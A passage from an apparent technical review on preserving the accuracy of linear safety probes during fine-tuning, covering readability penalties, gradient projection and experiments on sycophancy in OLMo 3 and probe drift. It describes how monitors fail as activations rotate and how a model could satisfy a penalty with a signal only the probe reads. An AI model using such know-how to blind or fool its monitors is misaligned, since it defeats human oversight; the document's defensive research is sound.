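A model can represent a concept without using it for a particular decision. Fel and colleagues therefore distinguish expression from reliance. *Expression* is how much of the concept is present in the model's activations or outputs. *Reliance* is how much a particular output would change if the concept changed. For example, a model that screens job applications may represent an applicant's gender, but its score shouldn't depend on gender. With harmful requests, we instead want the model's answer to rely on the concept of harm without expressing it.

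To measure reliance, let s(h) be the output of interest, written as a function of the activation at one layer, and let v be the concept's direction with length 1. The slope of s along v is:

g = ∇s(h) · v

The derivative g measures how much the output would change if the activation moved slightly along v. A reliance penalty adds λ times the average of g² to the task loss.

Suppose an activation h has two numbers and the first encodes the concept, so v = (1, 0). If the output is s(h) = 2h₂, its slope along v is zero. Changing the first number doesn't affect the output, so the output doesn't rely on the concept, but a probe can still read the concept perfectly from that number.

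A variant of the penalty multiplies the slope by the amount of the concept in the activation, which gives g × (h · v). Training can shrink this product by making the later layers stop using the concept or the earlier layers stop encoding it. Both make the output independent of the concept, but the second also removes the information the probe needs to predict it.

Fel and colleagues observed both outcomes with the bird photographs from the first section. In their training photographs, every waterbird appeared against water and every landbird against land, so a classifier could fit the labels using either the bird or the background. When they froze the image model and trained only a linear classifier on top, seven versions of the reliance penalty each gave more than 95% accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. This training could not affect the background probe,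 because the probe's input was frozen.

The results diverged when the whole image model was trained. Ordinary training reached 51.6% accuracy on the worst combination, and penalties at the last layer raised this to between 93% and 97.7%. The original background probe kept an AUROC near 1.0 with the slope penalty, but fell towards 0.5 with the most accurate penalties. These models had similar accuracy, so a developer who looked only at their behaviour couldn't have told which ones still had a working probe.

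### The sycophancy experiment with OLMo 3

Fel and colleagues then applied a reliance penalty to OLMo 3, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, during direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Earlier research had found that this stage made OLMo 3 more sycophantic. The team measured sycophancy by asking the model multiple-choice questions, challenging its answers, and counting how often it changed them.

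The cause is hard to find in the data. A language model judge labelled fewer than 1% of the training answers as sycophantic, and more of those were rejected than preferred. Removing the 30,000 pairs that scored highest on a sycophancy probe helped only slightly. The likely explanation is that the preferred answers came from a large model that is more than ten times as sycophantic as the small model that wrote the rejected ones. Training on the contrast may pass on sycophancy even though individual answers rarely show it.

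The penalty used the product version described above, with the preference margin as the output of interest. This margin measures how strongly the model favours the preferred answer over the rejected one. The concept direction was the difference, at layer 17 of 32, between average activations in conversations where the model gave in and those where it held firm. Because the direction could move, the team recomputed it every 10 steps. With the penalty, sycophancy stayed close to its level before preference training, and the average score on six benchmarks improved about as much as without it. The method also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters.

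The model's sycophancy hardly changed during training, but the original direction, used as a probe throughout, became worse at detecting it. Its AUROC fell from 0.981 to 0.931. The test set had 96 replies that gave in and 96 that held firm, so the number of pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from about 175 to about 636 out of 9,216. A refitted linear probe separated the test examples perfectly at every stage of training.

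These figures come from one run, and the test was easy. The replies came from ten fixed templates, such as "I stand corrected" for giving in, so a refitted probe could score perfectly by recognising stock phrases. The model's own replies would be a harder test. The figures also don't separate the effect of the penalty from that of preference training, which might have moved the direction without the penalty.

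Fel and colleagues also tested which weight changes kept sycophancy down. They took the model from ordinary preference training and replaced some of its blocks with those from a penalised model. Replacing single blocks above layer 17 did not reduce sycophancy. Replacing five consecutive blocks recovered up to 76% of the penalty's reduction when the last block was at layer 17 or just above it. The penalty had worked mainly by changing layers that feed the probe. Freezing those layers would have kept the probe's scores on the test replies unchanged, but it would also have ruled out this way of reducing sycophancy.

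## How can a training objective penalise the loss of readability?

A readability penalty tests a probe on labelled examples during training and increases the loss when the probe gets worse. Unlike a behaviour anchor, it responds when a rotation of the activations breaks the probe. Few published methods do exactly this, so the formulas labelled "constructed" below combine standard parts rather than come from a published method.

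### A penalty with a tolerance

The method starts with a reference set, a collection of labelled texts separate from the task's training data. A text has the label c = 1 if it contains the monitored concept and c = 0 if it doesn't. The model computes an activation h for the text, and the probe gives it a score s = w · h + b. The logistic function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) turns the score into a probability. The probe's error on one text is the cross-entropy:

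ℓ = −c log σ(s) − (1 − c) log(1 − σ(s))

This is close to zero when the probe gives the correct label a high probability, and it grows without limit as the probe becomes confidently wrong. Let R be the average of ℓ over the reference set. Training then minimises (constructed):

L = L_task + λ max(0, R_now − R_start − ε)

R_start is the value of R before training, and ε is a tolerance. Suppose R starts at 0.20 and ε is 0.05. The penalty is zero if R rises to 0.23, and 0.15λ if R rises to 0.40. The penalty is also zero if the probe improves.

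The formula uses cross-entropy instead of the AUROC because training needs a nonzero gradient. The AUROC depends on how many pairs are correctly ordered, and a tiny change in the scores usually leaves that number the same, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

Adding λR to the task loss would be simpler, but training would then keep pushing R down even when the probe predicted as well as before. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, faced the same choice when they tried to train one model on a series of tasks without it forgetting the earlier ones. They argued that minimising the loss on stored examples from old tasks together with the loss on the new task overfits the stored examples. Their method, GEM, instead lets the loss on the stored examples fall but not rise.

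The max in the formula softens that requirement. Training can exceed the tolerance, but each unit of excess adds λ to the objective. SOFT-GEM, a related method for continual learning, also replaces GEM's strict constraints with penalties of this kind, according to *GEM-Style Constraints for PEFT with Dual Gradient Projection in LoRA* (2026).

Because R is an average, gains on easy examples can hide losses on hard ones. A developer who monitors several concepts, or cares about one difficult group of prompts, can give each concept or group its own R and tolerance.

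### What the gradient does to an activation

The penalty affects the model through the gradient of ℓ with respect to the activation. The derivative of log σ(s) is 1 − σ(s), and the derivative of log(1 − σ(s)) is −σ(s). Therefore:

dℓ/ds = −c(1 − σ(s)) + (1 − c)σ(s) = σ(s) − c

The score changes with the activation at the rate w, so the chain rule gives:

∇ₕℓ = (σ(s) − c) w

The gradient always lies along the probe's direction, w. Its size is proportional to the probe's error, which is the gap between the predicted probability and the label. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it raises the scores of texts with the concept and lowers the scores of texts without it. If the probe gives a harmful prompt a probability of 0.99, the push is 0.01 times w. If it gives a harmless prompt a probability of 0.90, the push is 90 times as large and in the opposite direction.

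For example, if w = (1, 0), b = 0, and a harmful prompt has h = (0.5, 2), the score is 0.5 and the probability is 0.62, so the gradient is (0.62 − 1)(1, 0) = (−0.38, 0). A training step would raise the first component of h and leave the second unchanged.

When R exceeds the tolerance, the penalty multiplies this gradient by λ and divides it by the number of texts in the reference set, since it averages over them. If the probe averages over all the tokens in a prompt, each token's activation receives an equal share. Backpropagation, which computes gradients layer by layer, then carries the gradient down to the weights that produced the activation. Weights in the layers above the probe receive no gradient from the penalty.

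In an activation with 3,584 numbers, the penalty acts along one direction and leaves the 3,583 perpendicular directions free. The task and the penalty may still compete, because a change to one weight can move many texts' activations in several directions at once.

### A frozen probe or a refitted one

The simplest version keeps w and b fixed throughout training. It protects what the developer cares about most, which is being able to use the original probe unchanged (L1 on the five-level scale). Its main weakness is that it forces the model to keep the concept along the old direction, even when another arrangement would suit the new task better. Like realignment, it can also preserve the probe's mistakes.

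How the developer fits the probe before training therefore matters. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) showed that least-squares probes fitted without regularisation amplify directions along which activations barely vary but happen to correlate with the concept. Ridge regression, which adds a penalty on the size of w, reduces this effect. In a toy transformer and Llama-2-7B, moderate regularisation found directions that the model was more likely to use, but too much made this less likely again. A readability penalty built on an unregularised probe could preserve a direction that correlates with the concept only by chance in the fitting data.

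The alternative is to refit the probe as the model changes. The penalty then uses the error of the best available linear probe (constructed):

R*(θ) = min over w, b of R(θ, w, b)

Here θ stands for the model's weights. The best probe depends on θ, so it may seem that training would have to differentiate through the whole refitting procedure. The envelope theorem shows that this is unnecessary. Writing w* for the best probe's weights, the chain rule gives:

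dR*/dθ = ∂R/∂θ + (∂R/∂w)(dw*/dθ)

plus a similar term for b. But w* is the minimum, so ∂R/∂w is zero there and the last term disappears. The gradient on each activation is again (σ(s) − c)w, with the refitted w in place of the original. In practice, the developer refits the probe, holds it fixed while updating the model, and then refits it again.

The theorem requires a true minimum, but none exists if a probe separates the reference texts perfectly, because logistic regression can then always lower its loss by making w longer. Such separation is almost guaranteed when there are fewer texts than numbers in each activation. With 500 texts and 3,584 numbers, a linear probe can usually fit even random labels, so R* would stay near zero whatever happened to the concept.

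Adding a ridge term μ‖w‖² to the probe's loss ensures that the minimum occurs at finite weights. If the penalty is based on the same total, including the ridge term, the gradient formula still holds, because the ridge term doesn't depend directly on the model. Fitting the probe on half of the texts and measuring R on the other half guards better against overfitting, but the formula is then only approximate, because the probe minimises its error on the first half and the gradient of the error with respect to w isn't exactly zero on the second.

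Published methods often simplify this nested problem. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) fine-tunes networks so that editing a concept inside them changes their predictions. It treats the probe as fixed during fine-tuning, although the paper says the probe should ideally be re-optimised at the innermost level.

The closest published readability objective is RECAP, from the work by Dingeto discussed earlier. It trains small linear classifiers, called heads, together with the model:

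min over θ, φ of L_LM(θ) + λ L_φ(h(θ), y)

L_LM is the ordinary language-modelling loss, φ is the heads' weights, and y is a set of known facts about the text, such as whether a given word appeared recently. Each step updates both the model and the heads, so the heads follow the best probe without being completely refitted. The objective has no tolerance, so training makes the chosen content more readable than it was instead of only keeping it from becoming less readable. Dingeto measures the outcome with newly fitted probes, since a head trained alongside the model could adapt to it in ways that other probes don't.

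Refitting lets the model rearrange its activations, but it protects only a new linear probe's ability to read them (L2). The original probe can fail completely while R* stays flat. A developer who wants to keep a deployed monitor unchanged needs the frozen version; otherwise, they must replace the monitor with the refitted probe after training.

### Holding old scores or a subspace in place

Both versions so far need labels. A developer can avoid them by storing the probe's original score s⁰ for each reference text and penalising any change (constructed):

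M = average of (s − s⁰)²

Penalising the squared change in the probe's score, (s − s⁰)², gives a gradient of 2(s − s⁰)w on one activation, which again lies along the probe's direction. This penalty needs no labels, so the developer can use a much larger and more varied set of prompts. It also keeps scores near their old values, so the monitor's alarm threshold is likely to remain valid.

Matching the probe's original scores penalises improvement. If a harmful prompt's score rises from 0.5 to 3, the cross-entropy falls from 0.47 to 0.05, but the squared difference adds 6.25 to the loss. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato made the same objection to preserving a model's old predictions, because doing so prevents new training from improving performance on old tasks. Matching also preserves scores that were wrong to begin with.

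Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, used a similar penalty to preserve refusals. They passed activations through a sparse autoencoder, selected the features linked to refusal, and penalised the squared difference between current and original feature values on harmful prompts. To protect a probe, the penalty must also cover harmless prompts, because the probe fails if their activations drift to where those of harmful prompts are.

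Several probes may read the same layer, each with its own direction. Let the columns of U be perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span all of those directions. Anchoring this subspace means adding (constructed):

A = average of ‖Uᵀ(h − h⁰)‖²

where h⁰ is the original activation. With a single probe, this is the same as matching old scores apart from a constant factor. With many probes, it holds more of the activation in place, and if U spans every direction it becomes the whole-activation anchor that Kaczér and colleagues tested. The anchor fails in two ways. A large subspace leaves less room for learning, while a small one ignores parts of the concept that lie outside it.

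In *Confine to the Task, Anchor the Rest*, Kowsar, Medri and colleagues (2026) tried to preserve a model's general knowledge during fine-tuning with a penalty that keeps only 128 selected sparse-autoencoder features near their values in the original model. They chose features that are highly active on the new task's inputs but not among the most important for learning it, because they thought fine-tuning was most likely to disturb these. Keeping feature values stable is close to preserving a set of probe scores, but they measured general knowledge, not probe accuracy.

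The next table compares how the penalties respond to the same changes. It assumes that each change exceeds any tolerance and that the probe started as the best linear fit to the reference set.

| Change during training | Frozen probe | Refitted probe | Matching old scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations rotate away from w but stay separable | Penalty | No penalty | Penalty |
| Texts with and without the concept move further apart along w | No penalty | No penalty | Penalty |
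| Every score rises by 3 | Penalty | No penalty | Penalty |
| Activations move only at right angles to w | No penalty | No penalty | No penalty |
| Texts with and without the concept become indistinguishable | Penalty | Penalty | Penalty |

### Removing the harmful part of an update

Whereas a penalty adds a term to the training loss, gradient projection changes the task's own update so that it no longer worsens the probe's predictions. GEM introduced this approach for continual learning, and *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM* (Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues, 2018) gave a simpler formula.

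Let g be the gradient of the task loss and r the gradient of R, both with respect to the model's weights. A training step moves against g. If g · r is negative, a small step that lowers the task loss will raise R. A-GEM then replaces g with:

g̃ = g − [(g · r)/(r · r)] r

This is the gradient closest to g that doesn't raise R, to a first approximation. If g · r is zero or positive, g stays as it is. The original method computed r from the loss on stored examples of old tasks. Computing r from the probe's error instead turns this into a method for preserving readability (constructed).

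We can illustrate the projection by treating the activation itself as the model's parameters. In the earlier example, h = (0.5, 2) and the readability gradient is r = (−0.38, 0). If the task calls for a step of (−1, 1), then the task gradient is g = (1, −1). Because g · r = −0.38 is negative, the step would increase the probe's cross-entropy. The full step would move h to (−0.5, 3), reduce the score from 0.5 to −0.5, and raise the cross-entropy from 0.47 to 0.97.

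The formula subtracts (1, 0) from g, leaving g̃ = (0, −1) and a step of (0, 1). The activation moves to (0.5, 3) and the score doesn't change. The step retains the part of the task update that doesn't affect the probe. If the task step had been (1, 1) instead, g · r would have been positive and the step would have been applied unchanged, raising the score to 1.5.

In a real model, g and r have one number for every trainable weight. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied this projection to fine-tuning language models on data that contained harmful examples. The protected loss was a KL divergence from the original model on harmful prompts, so the method preserved behaviour rather than readability. The cosine between the task and safety gradients fell from 0.02 with entirely harmless data to −0.16 with entirely harmful data. At a cosine of −0.16, projection removes a component 16%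 as long as the task gradient and leaves a vector with 99% of the original length. The task may still lose more than 1% of its progress over a whole run, because it may need the removed component.

Projection has several weaknesses:

- **Steps have finite size.** The guarantee holds only for very small steps, and R can creep upwards over thousands of larger ones.
- **The reference gradient is noisy.** A small batch of reference texts may give an r that differs from the gradient on the full set.
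- **The optimiser can undo the projection.** Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, rescales each number in the update separately. If r = (1, 1) and the projected step is (1, −1), R stays level. If Adam then halves the second number, the step becomes (1, −0.5) and R rises.
- **Projection doesn't repair damage.** Once R has risen, projection only tries to stop it rising further.

Yi and colleagues address the last weakness by adding back a multiple of the safety gradient after projecting. A developer could add back a multiple of r in the same way whenever R exceeds its tolerance.

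When several concepts are monitored, training can constrain each probe separately or constrain only their average. GEM gives each old task its own constraint and solves a small optimisation problem at every step to satisfy them all. A-GEM averages the constraints into one, which is much faster but lets one task get worse as long as the average doesn't. An averaged constraint could therefore let a deception probe get worse while a harmfulness probe improves.

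Another option is to compute a projection once, before training. Peng and colleagues recorded the inputs to certain weight matrices on harmful prompts and found the directions in which those inputs hardly vary. They then restricted weight updates to these directions, so that each matrix would give nearly the same output as before on the recorded inputs. This constrains the entire output on those prompts, which is more than a probe requires.

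Restricting the weights doesn't fully control the activations, because if earlier layers change, an unchanged matrix receives different inputs and passes the difference on. Peng and colleagues therefore combine the projection with their activation penalty. Kowsar and colleagues also point out that the directions a task uses can overlap with those of other concepts. If the probe reads along w = (1, 0) and the task is allowed to write along (0.6, 0.8), moving one unit in that permitted direction changes the probe's score by 0.6.

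### The opposite of adversarial concept removal

A probe that is refitted while the model trains may look like part of an adversarial method. Developers have long used adversarial training to remove a concept, such as gender, from a model's activations. The probe learns to predict the concept, and the model learns to make the probe fail. In the notation above, the two objectives differ by one sign:

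- **Removing the concept:** minimise L_task − λR*(θ)
- **Keeping it readable (constructed):** minimise L_task + λR*(θ)

In concept removal, the probe's updates lower R and the model's updates raise it. Each time the model's updates hide the concept from one probe, the next probe can use whatever trace is left, so training may not converge. Even when removal succeeds, the concept may be hidden only from linear probes, as it was when LEACE was applied to the bird photographs.

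With a readability penalty, updates to the model and to the probe both lower R, so they do not work against each other. Training minimises a single total loss over the model and the probe together, and hiding the concept can only increase that loss. A different risk is that the model could satisfy the penalty by writing a signal that only the probe uses. A later section discusses this risk.

### Readability is different from a low score

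A penalty on the probe's score asks for less of the concept, while a readability penalty asks for a clear difference between texts that have it and texts that don't. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* uses a score penalty to make models less harmful or more honest. At each step, the model writes its own answers, and the probe scores every token. For a single probe, the loss is:

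L_probe = average of max(0, 1 + s)

A positive score indicates harmful or dishonest text, and the loss falls to zero only when every token scores −1 or lower. The method adds a KL anchor on ordinary instructions to preserve the model's general abilities.

On the harmful prompt with h = (0.5, 2), the score penalty would have the gradient (1, 0), so minimising it would push the score down. The readability penalty has the gradient (−0.38, 0), so minimising it pushes the score up. On a harmless prompt, both push the score down. They differ because the readability penalty depends on the label c, while the score penalty treats all of the model's answers alike.

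If the probe is frozen, its score can fall while the model keeps giving harmful answers. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* tries to prevent this by updating the probe on stored, labelled answers after each change to the model. The probe then learns to tell harmful answers from harmless ones while the model learns to lower the probe's score, so their updates can work against each other, which resembles adversarial removal.

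*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) also used probes as a training signal against unwanted content. A developer could in principle combine a penalty that lowers probe scores on the model's own answers with one that keeps stored harmful and harmless answers distinguishable. Evidence from score penalties alone doesn't show how well the combination would work, because the two penalties have opposing gradients on harmful texts.

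### Choosing the layer and the reference texts

To protect a deployed probe, the penalty must use the layer that the probe reads. If the developer has not yet chosen a layer, a middle one is a reasonable start. Kowsar and colleagues used layer 19 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning that concepts are easiest to read in the middle layers, before the last layers specialise in producing output. A penalty on a lower layer also takes less compute, since the model can stop processing a reference text at that layer. The penalty has no effect if fine-tuning changes only the layers above the probe, because those layers do not affect the activations that the probe reads.

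The reference set should contain the kinds of text the probe will be used on, including hard cases such as harmless requests with alarming words. It should also include examples in the style of the new training data, where the activations may move most. The developer needs separate labelled texts for fitting the probe, computing the penalty, adjusting the settings and running the final test. Otherwise, a good result might only show that the model had adapted to texts used repeatedly during training.

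The balance between positive and negative examples also matters. If only 1% of the reference texts contain the concept, a probe that always predicts a probability of 0.01 has a cross-entropy of just 0.056, even though it can't tell which texts contain the concept. With equal numbers of each, the best constant guess has a cross-entropy of 0.69. Dingeto ran into this problem when training heads to detect 512 mostly rare words. The heads lowered their loss by nearly always predicting that a word was absent, until the rare positives were given more weight.

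For concepts such as lying, the developer has to check during training whether the model still believes what the labels assume. One way is to ask the model about each claim in several neutral contexts and use only the claims it answers consistently. If a belief has changed, the developer should relabel the affected examples or remove them from the reference set. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reuses the original labelled answers, including those for honesty, at every refit. This works only while the labels remain valid.

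When examples leave the set, R_start must be recalculated from the original model's errors on those that remain. Otherwise, the current model's error would be compared with the original model's error on a different set of texts, which could create a penalty without any drift or hide a penalty that should apply.

### Setting the refit interval, tolerance and λ

A refitted probe can go out of date between refits, so that its gradient preserves a direction the model no longer uses. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* updates its probes after every change to the model, starting from their current weights, and also tests refitting them from scratch. A developer can choose the interval between refits by comparing the current probe with a newly fitted one on separate texts. The interval is too long if the new probe is clearly better.

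The tolerance has to allow for noise in each batch. Suppose the probe's errors on individual texts have a standard deviation of 0.4 and each batch has 64 texts. The batch's average error then has a standard error of 0.4/√64 = 0.05, so it would exceed R_start by more than 0.05 in about one batch in six, even with an undamaged probe. Most of this noise arises because some texts are harder than others. Comparing each text's current error with its own starting error removes that part, and requires storing only one number per text.

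To find a starting value for λ, the developer can compare the lengths of the task and readability gradients in the layers that feed the probe. If λ times the readability gradient is far shorter than the task gradient, the penalty may be too weak to stop the probe's decline. Another option is to adjust λ during training (a standard rule for constrained optimisation, applied here to a probe):

λ ← max(0, λ + η(R_now − R_start − ε))

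where η sets how fast λ changes. With this rule, the loss uses λ(R_now − R_start − ε) without the outer max, and λ rises for as long as the probe's error exceeds the tolerance. What a larger λ costs in task performance is the subject of a later section.

### Longer activations can lower the loss

The model can reduce cross-entropy without separating the examples any better. If b is zero and training doubles every activation, all the scores double. Their order stays the same, so the AUROC doesn't change, but correct predictions become more confident and their cross-entropy falls.

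This can hide a loss of readability. Suppose two harmful prompts score 1 and 0.4, and two harmless prompts score −1 and −0.4. The AUROC is 1.0 and the average cross-entropy is 0.41. After training, the harmful prompts score 4 and −0.1, and the harmless ones score −4 and 0.1. One of the four harmful-harmless pairs is now in the wrong order, so the AUROC has dropped to 0.75. But the average cross-entropy has fallen to 0.38, because the prompts that started at 1 and −1 are now much further from the boundary, so the penalty would be zero.

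Fitting the original probe to activations divided by their length, and applying the same division during training, removes the benefit of simply making them longer. The gradient on an activation then becomes:

(σ(s) − c)(w − (w · ĥ)ĥ)/‖h‖

where ĥ = h/‖h‖. The subtraction removes the part of the gradient that points along the activation, so the penalty can turn the activation but not lengthen it. The drawback is that any information in the length disappears from the probe's input.

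Dividing the activations by their length doesn't prevent easy examples from gaining more than hard ones lose. Adding a ridge term to a refitted probe doesn't solve the problem either, since longer activations let a shorter weight vector w produce the same scores. The developer therefore also needs to track the AUROC, recall at the deployed threshold and the average length of the activations.

### The training loop

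The following procedure (constructed) protects a frozen probe with the tolerance penalty:

1. Fit a regularised probe on the original model, choose an alarm threshold and freeze both.
2. Set aside labelled texts for the penalty, for adjusting the settings and for the final test. Store the probe's starting error on each penalty text.
3. Choose ε and an initial λ.
4. Draw a batch of task data and compute the task loss.
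5. Draw a batch of penalty texts with equal numbers of positive and negative examples. Run each through the current model up to the probe's layer and compute the probe's error.
6. Subtract each text's starting error from its current error, average the differences and subtract ε. If the result is positive, multiply it by λ and add it to the task loss.
7. Backpropagate the total through the model and update the model's weights, leaving the probe unchanged.
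8. At regular intervals, measure the original probe's AUROC and recall on the texts set aside for adjusting the settings, and compare it with a newly fitted probe. Check the length of the activations, and for concepts such as lying, check that the labels still hold. Adjust λ or the reference set if necessary.
9. Repeat steps 4 to 8 until training ends.
10. Test the original probe and a newly fitted one on the final test texts, and measure task performance. Compare the results with a second run that uses the same data and settings but has λ fixed at zero.

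To use projection, the developer computes the task and readability gradients separately in steps 6 and 7 and applies the A-GEM formula when they conflict. To protect a refitted probe, the developer updates the probe's weights before step 5, at an interval that the checks in step 8 support. The developer also measures R_start with the same fitting procedure.

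## What have experiments with readability penalties found?

None of the experiments below directly tests whether a penalty can keep a safety probe accurate. A direct test would fine-tune a language model on a useful task with an added loss whose only purpose is to preserve one specific probe's accuracy, then compare that accuracy with a run without the loss. The closest experiment trains a small model so that chosen words stay readable from its activations. The others protect a set of learned features or part of the weights, usually to preserve general knowledge, so they are weaker evidence about monitors. The next section covers experiments that use a probe's score to change behaviour, which raise separate problems.

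### Training chosen content to stay readable

RECAP, the objective from the previous section that trains linear heads together with the model, is the closest to a readability penalty. Dingeto first tried it on small models trained from scratch on 120,000 template stories. Each story fills five slots, such as a character's name, a place and an object, with three slots before the point where the heads read the activation and two after it.

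In all five runs, across two kinds of story, newly fitted probes read the designated slots with 100% accuracy. In ordinary models, probes read some comparable slots with only 55% to 72% accuracy. As expected, no head could read a slot that the story hadn't reached yet. The language-modelling loss rose by 0.001 nats, so the model gave the correct next token about 0.1% less probability on average.

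Dingeto then continued pretraining Pythia-160M, a small open language model, on 500 million tokens of general text. The heads read layer 6 and predicted which words from a chosen list had appeared in the last 64 tokens and which token stood eight positions back. The control model trained on the same text in the same order without the heads. The table gives the AUROC of new probes for the listed words and the rise in language-modelling loss. "Balanced" means the head loss gives extra weight to the rare cases where a listed word is present.

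| Words on the list | Head loss | λ | AUROC of a new probe | Rise in loss (nats) | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | None | 0 | 0.77–0.80 | Baseline | – |
| 8 | Unbalanced | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.047 | 1 |
| 64 | Unbalanced | 1.0 | 0.95–0.97 | 0.064 | 1 |
| 64 | Balanced | 0.1 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.010 | 3 |
| 512 | Balanced | 1.0 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.14–0.20 | 3 |

For 64 words with the balanced loss, the 95% interval for the increase in next-token loss is −0.015 to 0.034 nats, so the true increase could be zero. For 512 words, the model gave the correct next token 13% to 18% less probability, but λ was also ten times as large, so we can't attribute the whole increase in loss to the longer list. The single-seed results are noisy too. When Dingeto lowered λ in three steps from 1.0 to 0.03 with the unbalanced loss, the increase in next-token loss went from 0.064 to 0.027, 0.052 and then −0.003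 nats.

Making some content readable might make other content harder to read. In one story experiment, designating only some slots lowered probe scores on the rest from 0.21–0.27 to 0.10–0.15. This didn't happen on Pythia, where the readability of words outside the list stayed at the control level in all eight runs with heads.

Dingeto also used the new probes as a monitor. A second language model described Pythia's activations, and Dingeto used the probes to check whether each word it mentioned had really occurred. The probes ranked true claims above false ones with an AUROC of 0.965, compared with 0.823 on the control model. They had no advantage for words ranked just below the 64 on the list (0.66 compared with 0.70). Protection didn't extend even to similar content, so a developer would have to name each concept in advance.

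These results are at L2 on the five-level scale because every probe was fitted after training. They also mostly show that training can add readability, since the control probes started at about 0.8 and the heads raised that score. A developer with a working monitor wants to preserve readability rather than add it.

### What happens when the penalty stops

In a follow-up experiment that addresses preservation more directly, Dingeto fine-tuned the Pythia model with 64 readable words on 131 million tokens of web text, first without the heads and then with the head loss applied at every tenth step. The next table gives the results of new probes fitted at each stage. The listed words form two groups, and the last column is the accuracy in identifying the token eight positions back.

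| Stage | AUROC, first group | AUROC, second group | Earlier token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.983 | 0.992 | 99.1% |
| 250 steps without heads | 0.827 | 0.849 | 32.0% |
| 2,000 steps without heads | 0.789 | 0.812 | 16.9% |
| 2,000 steps, heads every tenth step | 0.849 | 0.900 | 89.1% |
| Control model after 2,000 steps | 0.770 | 0.793 | 13.6% |

Most of the added readability disappeared within 250 steps, or about 16 million tokens. Newly fitted linear probes also failed, so probe drift alone doesn't explain the loss, and realigning an old probe would not have helped. The same loss occurred with new text from the original corpus, which rules out the change of data as the main cause.

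Dingeto concludes that applying the heads at every tenth step gives most of the protection. This is true for the earlier token, but for the listed words the two groups kept only 37% and 55% of their original lead over the control model, compared with 9% and 10% without the heads. Each run used one seed, and Dingeto didn't measure how the occasional head loss affected language modelling.

Harmfulness remained much easier to read in Duan's tests, where refitted probes recovered nearly all of the AUROC lost in ordinary fine-tuning. A likely reason is that a chat model has to recognise harmful requests to refuse them, whereas a list of recent words was of little use to Pythia. If so, a penalty must be applied continuously to preserve content that the model doesn't need, but may be much less necessary for a concept that the model relies on.

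### An objective that destroyed the information

Before settling on RECAP, Dingeto tried an objective without external labels. One network described an activation in words, another rebuilt the activation from the description, and training pulled the original activation towards the rebuilt one. This removed content that probes could previously read, although the method seems like a reasonable way to make a model easier to describe. The removal happened at every strength tested and from every starting point.

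Suppose a story's activation is (3, 2), and the second number depends on whether the story is set in a forest or a market. If the description captures only the first number, the rebuilt activation might be (3, 0). Pulling the original activation towards the rebuilt one shrinks the second number towards zero for every story. The two activations then match almost perfectly, but no new probe can distinguish the forest from the market.

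The models' perplexity, a standard measure of how well they predict text, didn't change, so a developer watching only task performance would have missed the collapse. Dingeto reports that newly trained probes lost accuracy but doesn't say how much. RECAP avoids this particular failure because its heads must predict known facts about the text, and shrinking the relevant part of the activation makes that harder.

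### Training a model to suit a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds each activation from a few of its many learned features. It learns the features without labels, and researchers name them by looking at the texts or images that activate them most.

Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe two earlier projects that trained language models and autoencoders together from scratch, in what they call toy settings. One of these projects used a four-layer model that predicts Shakespeare one character at a time. It added the autoencoders' reconstruction error and a sparsity term to the model's loss:

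L = L_task + average over layers of λᵢ (reconstruction errorᵢ / ‖hᵢ‖ + sparsity lossᵢ)

Dividing by the activation's length stops the model from lowering the error by shrinking its activations. After training, the researchers fitted new autoencoders to this model and to an ordinary one. Across ten such pairs of models, the autoencoders for the regularised models usually lost less of the information needed for prediction at the same number of active features, although results for one layer were inconsistent. The regularised models also had a slightly lower task loss, perhaps because the extra term reduced overfitting on the small corpus.

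This is weak evidence that any particular concept became more readable. The penalty rewards activations that an autoencoder can rebuild, so training could satisfy it by removing detail, much as happened with Dingeto's failed objective. The autoencoder score could then improve and the task loss stay the same, so detecting the loss of detail would require a probe for that detail.

Chen and colleagues kept the autoencoder fixed and adapted an existing model to it. They inserted the autoencoder after one layer, so that the later layers received only its reconstruction, and trained low-rank adapters to minimise:

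KL(outputs with the autoencoder inserted ‖ original outputs)

Inserting an autoencoder makes a model worse at predicting text because the reconstruction is never perfect. In Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, training adapters on 15 million tokens closed 30% to 55% of the resulting gap in loss, compared with the same model and autoencoder without the adapters.

In these runs, Chen and colleagues adapted only the layers after the autoencoder. For any given text, the activations at the autoencoder's layer therefore stayed exactly the same, and so would the scores of every probe there. The loss gap shrank because later layers learned to work with imperfect reconstructions, and an adapter on just the next layer achieved 88% of the gain. The loss gap can therefore shrink without any change in what a probe can detect.

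In a second set-up, Chen and colleagues put adapters on every layer of Gemma-2-2B, which let the activations change, and then trained new probes on the autoencoder's features. The score for probes limited to one feature rose from 0.732 to 0.760, while the score in another version of the test barely changed (0.955 to 0.956). The features became slightly more useful for classification, but the experiment didn't track a safety concept or reuse an old probe.

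The adapters had little effect on general ability once the autoencoder was removed. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, went from 49.3% to 50.0% on the smallest model, from 70.0% to 68.8% on the middle one and from 72.1% to 72.7% on the largest. Chen and colleagues conclude that the method does no harm. That seems fair overall, although the drop on the middle model is about twice its standard error. The standard errors appear to reflect the number of test questions rather than repeated training runs, so they don't measure how much scores would vary between runs.

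Leaving the autoencoder in place reduces performance more. The adapted 2-billion-parameter model then scored 45.8% on MMLU, better than the 44.2% without adapters but still 3.5 points below the original model. The later layers can then use only what the autoencoder captures, which is a much stricter constraint than keeping one concept readable.

### Holding selected features in place

The concept-guided retention method of Kowsar and colleagues uses a frozen autoencoder to limit what fine-tuning changes. The previous section described its anchor on 128 features. The full objective has two extra terms:

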